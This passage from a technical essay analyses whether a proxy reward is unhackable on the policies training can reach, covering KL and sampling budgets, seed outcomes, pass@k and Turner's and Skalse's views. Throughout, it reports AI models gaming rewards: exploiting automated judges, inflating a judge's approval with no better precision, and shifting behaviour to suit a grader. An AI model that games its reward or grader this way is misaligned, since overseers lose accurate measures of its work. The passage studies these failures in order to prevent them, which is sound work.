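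Without a penalty, training produced a policy worse than the base policy in all five environments. The χ² penalty on visit counts beat both the base policy and the KL penalty in every environment. Its advantage over the KL penalty was largest in glucose control, where small changes in insulin doses add up to very different glucose levels.

The researchers chose the best penalty strength by measuring the true return, which a designer often cannot do. In traffic control, the χ² penalty worked best at a strength of 0.00004. At half that strength, the median was still good, but results varied enormously between runs. At a quarter of the best strength, the median fell to about −54,000.

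The theorem's recommended strength is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, which was 0.0002 in this environment. The best setting was a fifth of the standard deviation, which is enough only if the correlation r is at least 0.98. A strength equal to the full standard deviation would be enough for any positive correlation, and it gave a true return of −1,850, still better than the base policy's.

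### Repairing a proxy against a reference policy

A base-policy penalty works best when the base policy is already good. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider cases where no good base policy is available, and change the proxy instead. They repeatedly train a policy on the current proxy, have a person compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, and fit a correction to the proxy.

Theorem 4.3 states that if the trained policy is the same in two successive rounds, its true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. The proof depends on regret, which measures how much worse the actions in a run were than the best available actions. The reasoning is roughly as follows:

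1. The trained policy is optimal for the repaired reward, so all its runs have zero regret under that reward. No run of the reference policy can do better.
2. The repaired reward agrees with every preference collected so far. Since the policy has not changed, these include comparisons between its own runs and the reference policy's, so the person never preferred a reference run.
3. The person judges runs by their true regret and makes no mistakes. Every run of the trained policy therefore has true regret no higher than any run of the reference policy.
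4. A policy's average true regret is the difference between the best possible return and its own return, so the trained policy's true return is at least as high as the reference policy's.

The proof assumes that the person compares every possible pair of runs and that training finds an exactly optimal policy. The experiments did not meet these conditions. They used simulated preferences that were based on total reward instead of regret and contained random errors, and they trained policies with ordinary reinforcement learning. Even so, the repaired proxies produced policies that outperformed the reference policy in all four environments.

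This theorem directly implies that the two rewards are unhackable on the trained policy and the reference policy (Corollary 4.4). The guarantee is weak if the reference policy is bad. The method also worked well with a randomly initialized reference policy, but the theorem would then guarantee only that the result is at least as good as random behaviour.

The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens if training continues. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues optimized the repaired rewards for longer, the true return stayed the same or improved in traffic control and pandemic response, but eventually fell in glucose control.

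## Specifying which policies an optimizer can reach

Proving that a proxy is unhackable on the reachable set requires first describing that set. A description can be too broad and include policies that training would never produce, or too narrow and omit policies that it would.

A proof of unhackability still holds for the reachable policies if the specified set is too broad, but not necessarily if the set leaves some of them out. This is because adding policies to a set can create reversals but cannot remove any. Wahi proves a similar result for the largest amount by which the proxy return exceeds the true return, which is at least as great in a policy class as in any class it contains. However, broad sets often contain an open set of policies, and then only trivial or equivalent rewards are unhackable.

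Wahi's distinction between what a class can represent and what an optimizer finds also matters here, because a search through a large class of policies may miss an exploit that a search through a smaller class finds quickly. For example, someone can write an exploit into a prompt even if a training run that can adjust every weight in the network never finds it.

Five descriptions are available for language models:

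| Description | What it fixes | How to measure it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL budget | average divergence from the initial policy | compare the two policies' probabilities on sampled answers | which policies within the budget training finds |
| sampling budget | number of answers drawn from the initial policy | count how often a behaviour appears | changes in the policy during training |
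| network architecture | policies that some setting of the weights produces | test whether the network can fit a given policy | starting point, data and optimizer |
| prompt length | prompts available to a fixed model | count tokens | how much each prompt changes behaviour |
| outcomes over training seeds | everything about the run except its random choices | repeat the run | rare outcomes and other training set-ups |

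### A KL budget

For a language model, the KL divergence of a new policy π from the initial policy π₀ is easy to estimate by sampling answers y from π for a set of prompts x and averaging ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)).

A limit on this divergence also limits how common any one behaviour can become. Suppose an exploit has probability p on some prompt before training and q afterwards. The divergence on that prompt is then at least

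q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

If p is 1 in 10,000, raising the exploit's probability to 1% takes a divergence of 0.04. Raising it to 50% takes 3.9, and making it certain takes 9.2. But the budget is normally an average over prompts, so a policy with an average divergence of 0.04 could produce the exploit half the time on 1% of prompts and behave as before on the rest.

Most training methods do not set a budget directly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard objective, which is the proxy return minus τ times the divergence. This implies a budget if the proxy rewards lie between 0 and 1. The proxy return can then rise by at most 1, so any policy that beats the initial one on the objective has a divergence of at most 1/τ. With τ = 0.01, the implied budget is 100, far more than the 9.2 that would make the exploit certain. Some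 runs have no penalty, including those in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), which studies how language models learn to exploit automated judges.

Wahi gives a counterexample to the idea that a policy class is more vulnerable if it reaches farther from the initial policy. The initial policy gives three outputs equal probability, and their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 0. The true reward is zero for every output, so the proxy return equals the amount by which the proxy overstates the true return. Each of two classes contains the initial policy and one other policy. In the first class, the other policy has probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, and its divergence from the initial policy is 0.28. In the second, it has probabilities of about 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, and its divergence is 0.013. The largest overstatement is 0.33 in the first class and 0.40 in the second, although the divergence in the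 first class is about 20 times larger.

With a constant true reward, neither class can contain a reversal. If the true rewards are changed to [0, 0, 1], the second class contains one, because moving from the initial policy to the other raises the proxy return from 0.33 to 0.40 and lowers the true return from 0.33 to 0.27. In the first class, moving from the initial policy to the other lowers both returns to 0.15, so the rewards are unhackable there.

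A small KL budget still has some value. Suppose the proxy's error on single outputs, R̂ − R, always lies in an interval of width M. Wahi shows that moving a divergence d away from the initial policy changes the difference between the proxy and true returns by at most

M √(d/2).

The bound follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits total variation distance to √(d/2). With M = 1 and d = 0.02, the proxy can overstate the improvement over the initial policy by at most 0.1. If the proxy return has risen at all, the true return cannot have fallen by as much as 0.1. At d = 2 the bound reaches 1, the full width of the error, so it no longer restricts how much the proxy can overstate the improvement.

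### A sampling budget

A behaviour with probability p appears at least once in n independent draws with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An exploit with a base probability of 1 in 10,000 therefore has about a 9.5% chance of appearing in 1,000 draws, an even chance in about 6,900, and a 95% chance in about 30,000.

These numbers describe the reachable policies well for best-of-n sampling. If the exploit has the highest proxy reward, best-of-1,000 returns it 9.5% of the time. A KL budget is much looser here. By a bound Wahi cites, best-of-n has a divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000, but some policies with that divergence produce the exploit about 71% of the time.

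Sampling from the initial policy is a poorer guide to training, partly because training draws many more samples. If an exploit never appears in 1,000 test answers, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 0.3%. Each run in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* samples 76,800 answers (300 training steps, 32 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt). An exploit with a probability of 0.3% would appear about 230 times in such a run, even if training did not make it more likely.

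The policy also changes as it trains. Suppose an exploit requires two independent steps, each with an initial probability of 1%, so that the exploit has a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the proxy also rewards the first step by itself, training may raise that step's probability to 90%. The exploit then has a probability of 0.9% and is almost certain to appear in the next 1,000 draws.

### Network architecture and prompt length

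The architecture gives the broadest of the five descriptions, because it leaves out the starting point and the optimizer. Training seems to use only a small part of what a network can represent. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that the dominant rank-1 part of the change to each weight matrix, its single most important direction, recovers over 99% of the gain in reasoning performance from reinforcement learning.

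This is evidence of a bias towards simple changes, but a change in one direction can still be large. If a single direction controls how often a model uses an exploit, moving far enough along it makes the exploit nearly certain. The result also concerns gains in performance, and the remaining directions may matter for hacking. In the earlier experiment with a planted loophole, keeping only the directions learned from clean examples prevented the collapse in true reward that ordinary training produced. This suggests the loophole depended on other directions.

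Limiting prompt length makes the set of policies finite, since a finite vocabulary then allows only finitely many prompts. Theorem 2 on finite sets then applies, but there are so many policies that it is useless in practice. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of up to 20 tokens.

A short prompt does not guarantee a small change in behaviour, because one line can change a model's answers more than a page of examples does. Wahi separates limits on the text, such as a maximum number of edits, from limits on behaviour, such as a KL budget. A cap on edits per round also does not limit the total over many rounds. In a production system Wahi describes, one prompt change raised an automated judge's approval rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision at finding defects stayed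 the same.

### Outcomes over training seeds

Repeating a training run with different random seeds gives the most direct evidence of which policies an optimizer reaches. *SimHack* (2026), a paper on predicting when reward hacking will begin, specifies a run by its initial policy, the order of its training prompts, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of answers per prompt. The seed determines the remaining random choices. The distribution of policies estimated from these runs applies only to that specification, so a developer who changes the learning rate needs new runs.

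The result also depends on what counts as hacking and on how long training lasts. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) counts a run as hacking if exploits outnumber correct answers or if accuracy falls below half of the base model's, and reports the share of seeds that meet this criterion. Because hacking starts at different times in different runs, the researchers train long enough for the behaviour to settle. Shorter training could make the same set-up look safer. The criterion ignores smaller reversals, which a test for unhackability would have to count.

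An average over seeds may describe a policy that no run produces. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models on puzzles with nine rules that each required the same new skill. Of 210 runs, 138 learned the skill for no rule, 53 learned it for all nine, and only 19 fell in between. When results divide this sharply, a few seeds can miss one of the outcomes. If 30% of runs learn an exploit, there is a 34% chance that none of three runs will learn it.

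### Whether training goes beyond what the base model samples

Much of the evidence on reach comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. Researchers usually measure reach with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over problems.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares base models with versions of them trained by reinforcement learning on several mathematics benchmarks. Training starts directly from the base model, without first imitating example answers, so the comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. The trained models solve more problems when k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, is small. As k grows to the tens or hundreds, the base models consistently catch up and then overtake them.

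To see how this can happen, suppose the base model solves one problem with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.02, and training changes these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.001. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%. But pass@100 falls from about 93% to 55%, because the trained model almost never produces a correct answer to the second problem.

*The Invisible Leash* (2025) likewise concludes that the training methods of the time mainly preserved solutions the base model could already sample and added few new ones. It also cites an opposing study, which argues that this pattern appears only in domains where the base model was already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can substantially expand reasoning in other domains.

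Another objection is that pass@k counts correct answers reached by faulty reasoning, which a base model can produce with enough attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an answer only if both the reasoning and the result are correct, and reports that reinforcement learning then improves on the base model for every k. This is a good reason to doubt pass@k as a measure of reasoning. But pass@k is still the relevant measure for reward hacking, because a checker that tests only the final answer also rewards faulty reasoning.

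*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard training tends to stay within the base model's range. It explains that training reinforces only correct answers it has sampled, so a problem on which every sampled answer fails provides nothing to reinforce. The paper argues that a curriculum, which controls the order of training tasks, can take a model beyond that range. The two-step exploit above shows how an intermediate task could help, since success on one step makes the other much easier to find.

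Pass rates before training are also useful for choosing a starting model. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which pass@k at large k predicted performance after reinforcement learning better than the model's initial scores did. Gains at k = 1 can be large. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model trained for software and office work, says that the model reliably solved roughly 10% of its competitive programming problems at the start of training and roughly 70% by the end. These figures do not show how many of the problems the initial model could have solved with hundreds of attempts.

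The dispute matters less for reversals than for reasoning. Pass@k measures which answers a model can produce, but policies also differ in how often they produce each answer. Training that only reweights existing answers can turn a policy that uses an exploit once in 10,000 answers into one that uses it almost every time. All the reversals in the three-output examples came from reweighting. Even if reinforcement learning only produced answers that the base model could already sample, it could still reach policies with far lower true returns.

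### How many successes training needs

Because Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues built their own training world, they could measure exactly how often the initial model used the rewarded action. They trained the models from scratch on 9 million text games in which the player has to get past obstacles such as a locked chest. A familiar tool, such as a key, usually works, but occasionally it never will, and the player needs a different tool, such as a hammer. For rules that fail 5% of the time, switching tools after two failures is the better choice. The researchers varied how often players in the training games made this switch, from 1 in 23 decisions to 1 in 23,000.

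They then used GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. A standard run had 102,400 attempts. When players had switched in at most 1 of 232 decisions, none of 90 runs learned to switch. Training cut the initial model's small probability of switching by a quarter to a half, because it kept rewarding the familiar tool.

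More training changed the result. When the researchers increased the number of attempts at the 1 in 232 level by a factor of four or eight, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch. A behaviour that looks unreachable may therefore only require more training.

The best predictor was the expected number of successful groups, meaning groups in which at least one attempt uses the new action and wins. If a single attempt does so with probability q, a group of N attempts succeeds with probability

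1 − (1 − q)^N.

One can calculate the sum of these probabilities over all the groups in a run before training starts. Among 400 runs, the policy learned the action in about one in ten of those with a sum of 10, about half of those with a sum of 35, and about nine in ten of those with a sum of 80.

Counting attempts worked less well because a second success in the same group adds little. When players switched in 1 of 23 decisions and the number of attempts was fixed at 102,400, 9 of 10 runs with groups of 4 learned the action, but only 1 of 10 runs with groups of 256 did. The runs with groups of 256 covered 400 problems, and at a 5% failure rate, switching would earn a reward in only about 20 of them.

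The policies an optimizer can reach also depend on how its sampling budget is divided. One continuous run learned the action for 9 of 10 seeds. When the researchers split the same budget into eight runs, each starting from the base model, at least one run succeeded for only 3 of 10 seeds. Restarting discards a run's progress towards its first successes. A description of the reachable set therefore has to include how the samples are divided between runs, as well as their total number.

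GRPO treats rewarded exploits the same way as rewarded skills, so the count should also apply to exploits, although the paper does not test this. In a run with 9,600 groups of 8 answers, as in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, an exploit with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per answer would succeed in about 8 groups on average. By the thresholds from the puzzles, slightly fewer than one run in ten would learn it. At a probability of 1 in 2,000, the count rises to about 38, and roughly half of runs would learn the exploit.

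These thresholds will not transfer unchanged to large models. The puzzle models had at most 85 million parameters, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could not repeat the test on a 7-billion-parameter model because it did not play whole games reliably. In their 910 further runs, a lower learning rate or a simpler optimizer doubled or tripled the required number of successful groups, and a KL penalty raised it by about half. In every variant, the number of successful groups predicted the outcome better than the number of attempts or problems.

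Sampling a model's outputs on a task can miss an exploit that the model later learns from other tasks. In one experimental run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine rules during training, yet its probability of using the tool there rose by 93 percentage points, because it had learned from the other rules to switch after a failure.

### Predicting which exploits and traits spread

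*SimHack* reports that the most common exploit before training is not always the first to take over, and that a higher initial rate of hacking does not necessarily lead to an earlier start. A policy that rarely hacks at first may discover an exploit during training and amplify it quickly. The paper concludes that a forecast needs the whole specification of the run as well as the initial policy.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* describes a test with many competing exploits. Before training begins, the researchers record how exposed it is to each exploit. They then train models with a language-model judge as the only source of reward. Every 10 steps, they collect 200 answers and count the wrong ones that the judge accepts. An exploit counts as found when its share of answers is at least 5 percentage points above its starting level at two consecutive checks. This criterion keeps the judge's original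 errors from counting as hacking, but it misses exploits that remain rare. The main runs combine four judges, two sets of problems and three seeds, and the comparison covers 462 patterns.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give an exact formula for how any measurable trait changes in one update. Let ω be an answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before, and let s be the amount of the trait in the answer. The average of ω under the old policy is 1, and the new average of the trait is the old policy's average of ωs. Hence

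change in the trait = E[ωs] − E[s] = Cov(ω, s).

This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology, with each answer's trait held fixed. It extends the covariance condition for tilted policies to any optimizer. Setting s to the true reward gives the change in true return, and setting it to the proxy reward gives the change in proxy return. An update produces a reversal exactly when ω covaries positively with one reward and negatively with the other.

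A trait can spread during training without being rewarded itself if it tends to appear in rewarded answers. Soubki and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that included a hint from the user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When hints were right at least half the time during training, the resulting models followed almost every wrong hint in a later test.

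The formula also implies that reweighting cannot spread a trait that no answer shows. This rarely rules out a trait for a language model, which gives nearly every possible answer some probability. A model's starting probabilities still matter, because common behaviours get more chances to earn a reward, which can make them more common still. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates this effect.

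*Physics of RL* models the competition between local skills and reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what will earn a high reward. In this model, reward-seeking can start with a lower probability and still dominate if the training tasks are diverse enough. The boundary where it begins to dominate is close to a straight line when starting probability and task diversity are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

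A simple count gives a boundary of this kind. If n training samples are divided equally among m environments, a local trick that works in only one environment, and has starting probability a there, earns about na/m rewards. A general strategy that works in every environment, with starting probability b in each, earns about nb. The two are equal when b = a/m, so doubling the number of environments halves the starting probability that the general strategy needs to match the local trick. The count assumes that success in one environment fully strengthens the strategy in every other. Van der Weij and colleagues' framework in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) similarly predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

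There is some evidence that this trait can grow in a large model. Apollo Research measured how far models changed their behaviour to suit what they believed a grader preferred. The average shift was 33% for an open model with 120 billion parameters and 86% for a version deliberately trained to hack rewards. We can infer little from this result about how often ordinary training has the same effect.

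Developers can also look for exploits without predicting what training will do. For the Beam model's office tasks, automated attackers received each task and its grading rules, then tried to earn credit without doing the work. One judge checked whether the result satisfied the rules, and another checked whether it achieved the task's purpose. Disagreements between the judges revealed tasks that a model might exploit. Such a search can find exploits that reinforcement learning would never reach, which doesn't invalidate a proof of unhackability, but it can't rule out other exploits.

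### Sudden onsets in more capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied the capability of simulated agents, for example by changing the size of their networks. More capable agents often had higher proxy returns and lower true returns. The change was sometimes abrupt, as in a version of the highway task where only the larger networks learned to block the on-ramp. A reachable set measured with a small network may therefore not include what a slightly larger network does.

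Later results suggest that behaviour can change abruptly without an abrupt change in ability. In the puzzle experiments, the chance that a run learns the new action rises from 10% to 90% as the expected number of successful groups goes from 10 to 80. If a better model initially produced an exploit eight times as often, that alone could turn learning the exploit from a rare outcome into the usual one. Network size had no detectable effect on the number of successful groups required between 1.3 million and 85 million parameters. True return can also fall suddenly within a single run, as it did after a long plateau in the softmax example.

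Hacking also does not always increase with capability. In December 2026, TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reported results from a benchmark by the security startup Gray Swan. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8% of cases, the lowest rate of any model tested. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each hacked in 4.1% of cases, and several other companies' models did so in 10% or more.

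These rates describe finished models, whose developers may have trained them not to hack, so they don't contradict the earlier finding about agents trained on a flawed proxy. Further optimization can also easily reach an exploit that a model rarely uses. If each attempt has a 0.8% chance of an exploit, 100 independent attempts have a 55% chance of including at least one.

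## Whether unhackability on the reachable set makes a proxy safe to optimize

Under the strict criterion, a proxy and the true reward must have no reversal on the set of all policies. Under the restricted criterion, they must have none on the reachable set. A designer who calls a proxy safe on the restricted criterion relies on four premises:

1. Only policies that training produces can do harm.
2. The designer can bound the reachable set before training.
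3. If that set contains no reversal, optimizing the proxy does no harm.
4. The designer can establish that there is no reversal without knowing the true reward.

### Only policies that training produces can do harm

A policy that nobody runs has no effects, so a reversal that involves it does no harm. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training never gets near many of the policies that score highest. Real agents do not explore exhaustively, he says, because an agent that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself. By contrast, some learning algorithms, such as value iteration, provably converge to the best policy for a reward. Value iteration repeatedly updates its estimate of each state's value from the estimates for neighbouring states, so a large reward anywhere eventually affects behaviour everywhere. If a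 very rewarding drug existed on the other side of the world, value iteration would produce a policy of travelling there to take it.

This argument rules out only very rare behaviours. In a training run that samples 76,800 answers, an exploit with a probability of one in ten million per answer has less than a 1% chance of appearing, unless training raises that probability.

Turner mainly argues that trained agents probably won't come to value reward for its own sake. Even if that is right, training can still find exploits. The softmax policy that chooses between a worthless output, a good one and a rare exploit has no goals, yet gradient training eventually leads it to the exploit.

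The premise also doesn't cover selection by the proxy after training. In the same example, gradient training reached a true return of about 0.99 without a reversal, leaving the exploit with a probability of about 0.4%. If the developer stops training there but gives users whichever of n answers the same proxy scores highest, users will see the exploit with probability 1 − 0.996ⁿ. At n = 100, that probability is about a third, and the true return falls to about 0.3.

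The developer could count this selection as part of the optimizer, so that the reachable set includes the policies it produces. That is the right definition, but the proxy is hackable on the larger set. Wahi describes other changes that can accumulate while the model's weights stay the same, such as revisions to a shared prompt or to the selection settings. If the developer also repairs the judge after discovering an exploit, the proxy changes, and the old proof does not cover the new one.

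Search can also extend a fixed model's reach. In the discussion of Turner's later post *Many arguments for AI x risk are wrong* (2024), a commenter notes that one copy of a Go or chess program can beat another with the same weights as often as one likes if it has enough time to search ahead. The commenter concludes that safety is a property of the whole system.

The definition of hackability holds the environment fixed, but the environment may also change. The grid with diamonds and rocks had no reversals until it contained a switch that altered the observed rewards. Wahi gives the example of an agent that gains access to a file system containing the answer key. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward function could in principle rule out all tampering if the state includes its effects. The designer would then have to describe the sensors, files and scoring programs as part of the environment,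 including any the system might later gain access to.

### The designer can bound the reachable set before training

The reachable set changes with the initial model, the optimizer and the budget, so a guarantee of unhackability on that set can stop holding when any of them changes. More capable systems have often reached exploits that weaker ones did not. In the three-output example, switching to natural policy gradient, or starting from a model that produces the exploit as often as the good output, makes the true return fall much earlier.

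One response is to limit the guarantee to a particular model, optimizer and budget, and to establish it again when any of them changes. This can work for each run separately, but it doesn't cover a decision to replace the old model with the new one because the new one has a higher proxy return. Even if neither run contains a reversal, a policy from one can still have a higher proxy return and a lower true return than a policy from the other.

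Whether designers can predict the reachable set well enough depends partly on the kind of system. In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the scope of *Reward is not the optimization target* to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly and do not plan with a model of the environment. A commenter in the 2024 discussion objected that systems like AlphaGo also search directly for actions with high scores, and expected most of the danger to come from such systems. Turner replied that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, still played extremely well without its tree search, and that direct optimization had not worked at scale.

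Another commenter asked about training a system for a very long time on the outcomes of its actions, until it pursues goals in many kinds of situations. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, but not that it would obviously end in disaster. Turner's confidence about language models was thus about those with only light reinforcement learning after pretraining, and it offers little help in bounding the policies that much longer training would reach.

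In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* (2025), Joar Skalse, first author of the paper that defined hackability, gives a reason to expect difficulty. A chess program that imitates strong players may become slightly better than any of them by combining their best play, but it needs something like reward optimization to invent completely new strategies. Skalse considers reward optimization especially important because, unlike every other way of giving an AI system goals, it is not limited by what people already know how to do.

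When developers optimize a proxy, they cannot list in advance the policies that training could reach. They can limit the set, for example by capping the KL divergence from the initial model, but it is normally still too large for any useful proxy to be unhackable on it. More proxies would be unhackable on a smaller set, but to specify such a set, developers have to predict the course of training in much more detail.

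### If the set contains no reversal, optimizing the proxy does no harm

Unhackability concerns how policies compare with each other, so it does not establish that any of them is good. A harmful initial policy can remain equally harmful throughout training without producing a reversal. Skalse and colleagues contrast unhackability with *ε-value alignment*, which requires a policy's true value to be close to the best possible in every state, and note that neither property implies the other.

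A test of the initial policy fills much of this gap. Let c be the lowest true return that the designer would accept, and suppose that:

1. the initial policy π₀ has a true return of at least c;
2. the reachable set includes π₀ and contains no reversal;
3. training produces a policy π with a higher proxy return than π₀.

If π had a lower true return than π₀, the two would form a reversal, which unhackability rules out. The true return of π is therefore at least c. The designer needs only one absolute measurement and can make it before training.

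This repair does not cover ties in the proxy return. In the extreme case, all policies in the set tie, so the proxy is trivial on the set and passes the test automatically. Suppose a language model receives easy and hard prompts equally often. The proxy gives 1 on easy prompts and 0 on hard ones, whatever the answer. The true reward is 1 for a good answer to an easy prompt and 0 otherwise. Every policy has a proxy return of 0.5, so no reversal is possible. Yet the true return is 0.4 for a model that answers 80% of easy prompts well and 0 for one that answers none of them well.

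An exact gradient step on this proxy would not change the model. But sampling noise, or a second objective such as brevity, could move it from the better policy to the worse one, and the proxy return would not reveal the change.

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition does count this proxy as hackable. The proxy's correlation with the true reward under the first model is about 0.82, and one of the policies with the highest proxy return has a lower true return than that model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe Laidlaw's definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. That is wrong when the proxy's best policy and the reference policy have equal proxy returns. It is right when the best policy's proxy return is strictly higher, because a loss of true return then means that the proxy and the true reward rank the two policies in opposite orders.

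Laidlaw's definition can also be stricter than unhackability on the reachable set, because it depends on the best policy for the proxy even if training never reaches that policy. In the three-output example, that policy always chooses the exploit, so the proxy is hackable in Laidlaw's sense even if the developer stops training at the peak of the true return.

The true return may also stay flat while the proxy return rises. In Wahi's production case, a prompt change raised a judge's approval rate but not the system's precision. If precision is the true reward, this is not a reversal. But if a company deploys such a system only when approval exceeds a set level, the prompt change could put an unimproved system into use, and people's misplaced trust in it would cause harm. To exclude such cases, the designer has to require that the true return rise by a minimum amount, not only that it not fall.

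### The designer can rule out reversals without knowing the true reward

We can verify that a set contains no reversal only if we know something about how the true reward ranks its policies, so the restricted criterion looks circular.

Partial knowledge can be enough, so this isn't fully circular. Earlier results showed that a bound on the angle between the rewards, on their correlation under a base policy, or on the probability and size of the proxy's errors can limit how far the true return falls. But any such bound needs justification. Skalse writes that no type of data shows a reward function directly, so every method for learning one assumes some relationship between rewards and data. Training from human preferences, for instance, usually assumes that people's choices reflect the true reward apart from random errors of a particular form. If that assumption is wrong, the calculated bound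 may be wrong too. Skalse therefore asks how much a learned reward changes when the assumptions behind it are slightly false.

A developer can also compare policies directly. For 100 checkpoints with different proxy returns, sorting by proxy return reduces the number of comparisons from 4,950 to 99.

Each comparison can still require judging many answers. Suppose the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and accuracy falls from 60% to 59% between two checkpoints. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, someone would have to judge nearly 38,000 independent answers from each checkpoint. Detecting a fall from 60% to 55% would take about 1,500 from each. A designer who ignores small reversals therefore has far fewer answers to judge.

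Wahi cautions that such checks can miss a judge's rare mistakes. The judge can agree with reference labels on ordinary answers and still make a rare kind of mistake that becomes common once a model learns to exploit it during training. Wahi also warns that if developers repeatedly use the same test questions to decide when to stop, those questions become part of the optimization, and developers then need a final set that has played no role in any earlier decision.

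Testing a model on new questions can reveal that it has memorized the old ones, but it does not expose a bias that the judge applies to every question. A second judge may expose that bias, unless both judges share it.

Planted test cases require even less knowledge of the true reward, because the designer only has to know the correct answers to the planted items. Wahi describes items whose official answer is deliberately wrong, so that ordinary reasoning should not produce it. A model that gives that answer may have gained access to the hidden labels. But it could also have matched the answer by coincidence, and the test would miss an exploit that works only on other items.

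All these checks require policies that already exist. A developer can use them to decide when to stop training or which checkpoint to reject, but not to establish before training that a proxy is safe.

### Which criterion to use

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" but defend it as a starting point for theory. They conclude that, in practice, developers must prevent reward hacking by limiting the possible policies or controlling optimization. They consider learned rewards almost certainly hackable, and recommend training a policy on them in a safe, controlled setting and validating it before deployment.

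They also suggest alternatives to reward optimization, such as imitation learning and quantilizers. A quantilizer chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction of a base policy's actions. In the three-output example, choosing from the top tenth would produce the exploit 10% of the time and the good output 90% of the time, for a true return of 0.8. Choosing from the top hundredth would always produce the exploit, so the designer still has to decide how much optimization is safe.

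Shang and colleagues argue that judging a proxy requires considering the initial policy and the learning algorithm. Even a proxy that satisfies the strict criterion may be a poor choice for a particular run, because training on it can stall. But their results do not fully support the restricted criterion either, since it would exclude beneficial errors that begin with a reversal.

Turner would give up both criteria. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* (2022) argues that designers do not need an objective that is safe for a capable agent to maximize. Turner expects the search for one to fail, with 95% confidence that any objective meant to be safe in this way would have inputs that score highly for reasons unrelated to its purpose. On this view, rewards are tools for shaping an agent. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it for lifting its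 front paws, even though the trainer does not want the dog to stop there. David Udell, whom the essay quotes, compares this to raising children, where it can be fine to encourage behaviour for a while that one would not want perfected in adulthood.

The dog example is a good objection to requiring that no stage of training contain a reversal, but it does not show how to tell in advance which temporary rewards will turn out well. Turner identifies predicting how training shapes an agent's later behaviour as the central unsolved problem, so most of the difficulty remains even if the criteria are abandoned. Skalse wants numerical guarantees that rest on explicit assumptions, and doubts that experiments alone can give enough assurance for very powerful systems. Skalse concedes that a theory of rewards does not help with inner alignment, the problem of getting a system to adopt the goal it was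 trained on, and that this may be the bigger problem.

The choice also depends on who will use the proxy. A developer who trains one model from a known start can reasonably consider only the policies that run can reach, including through any selection after training. Someone who publishes a reward model has to consider every policy its users might reach, because they will use it with different initial models, optimizers and budgets, and the results can vary as sharply as they did in the experiments by Shang and colleagues. Including all those policies brings the restricted criterion much closer to the strict one.
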